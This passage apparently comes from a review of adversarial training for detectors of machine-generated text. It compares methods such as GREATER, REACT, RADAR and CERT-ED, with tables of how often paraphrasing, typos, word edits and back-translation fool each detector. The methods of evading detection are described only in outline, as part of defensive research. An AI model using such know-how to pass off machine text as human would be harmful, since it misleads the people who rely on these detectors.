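An attack can still use gradients on text if it changes embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a network. Embeddings are continuous, so the attack can change them in small steps, but the result usually matches no actual word. A classifier trained against this attack may therefore learn to resist changes that no writer can make.

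Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, compared two such methods, VAT and TAVAT, with detectors trained against a learned attacker. Their system, GREATER, updates the attacker and the detector in the same training step. A small network learns which words in a given text matter most to the detector, and a search replaces those words until the detector is wrong, then undoes any replacements it did not need. The attacker uses only the detector's outputs and takes gradients from a substitute model.

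The table gives average attack success, the percentage of attacks that fool the detector. The middle column covers five published attacks that search for effective word changes.

| Defence | 11 kinds of altered text | 5 published attacks | GREATER's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.75% | 60.12% | 96.58% |
| VAT | 34.28% | 52.70% | 89.26% |
| TAVAT | 35.07% | 70.15% | 85.02% |
| CERT-ED | 14.66% | 8.59% | 62.17% |
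| RADAR | 17.07% | 11.30% | 71.04% |
| GREATER | 1.78% | 5.68% | 46.08% |

In the only direct comparison among these systems, training on embedding gradients gave almost no protection, while training with either learned attacker gave a lot. But CERT-ED, which only augments the training data with altered texts, did better than RADAR in all three columns, so most of the improvement did not require a learned attacker.

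RADAR was trained against a paraphraser, and its weaknesses reflect that. Paraphrasing succeeded against it only 2.08% of the time, less often than against GREATER, but adding typing errors succeeded 41.52% of the time. GREATER resists a wider range of changes, although the attacker it was trained with still succeeds almost half the time.

Training against a stronger attacker also made the detector more robust. As Li and colleagues raised the attacker's query limit during training, the success rate of paraphrasing attacks against the finished detector fell from 10.80% to 3.45%. By contrast, stronger generators did not produce more robust classifiers in Wang and Yu's experiments with different generator inputs.

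Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, trained a detector called REACT on only 32 to 256 labelled texts. The language model that rewrites texts to attack the detector stays frozen. The attack improves because a substitute detector learns to imitate the real one and selects the most human-like and the most machine-like text collected so far as examples for the rewriting prompt. Each training step produces a rewrite, updates the substitute, updates the detector and adds the rewrite to the collection.

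Two measures keep this training stable. The detector's loss gives rewrites less weight, since machine-labelled texts would otherwise dominate it. An additional contrastive term pulls the detector's internal representations of a text and its rewrite together if they have the same label, and pushes them apart if they don't.

Duan and colleagues tested REACT on four datasets against word edits, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and rewriting to sound more human. These attacks succeeded 10.04% of the time on average, 3.66 percentage points less than against the best competing detector in each setting. REACT averaged 93.60% accuracy on unaltered text, compared with 87.23% for GREATER and 85.35% for RADAR with the same base network.

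RADAR's results varied widely with so little training data. With 256 training texts from RAID, the hardest of the four datasets, its accuracy averaged 77.15% over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 23.51 points. REACT reached 92.43%, with a standard deviation of 1.52 points. But with only 32 texts, REACT's accuracy was 79.30%, below the 86.40% of Fast DetectGPT, a statistical detector that needs little or no training.
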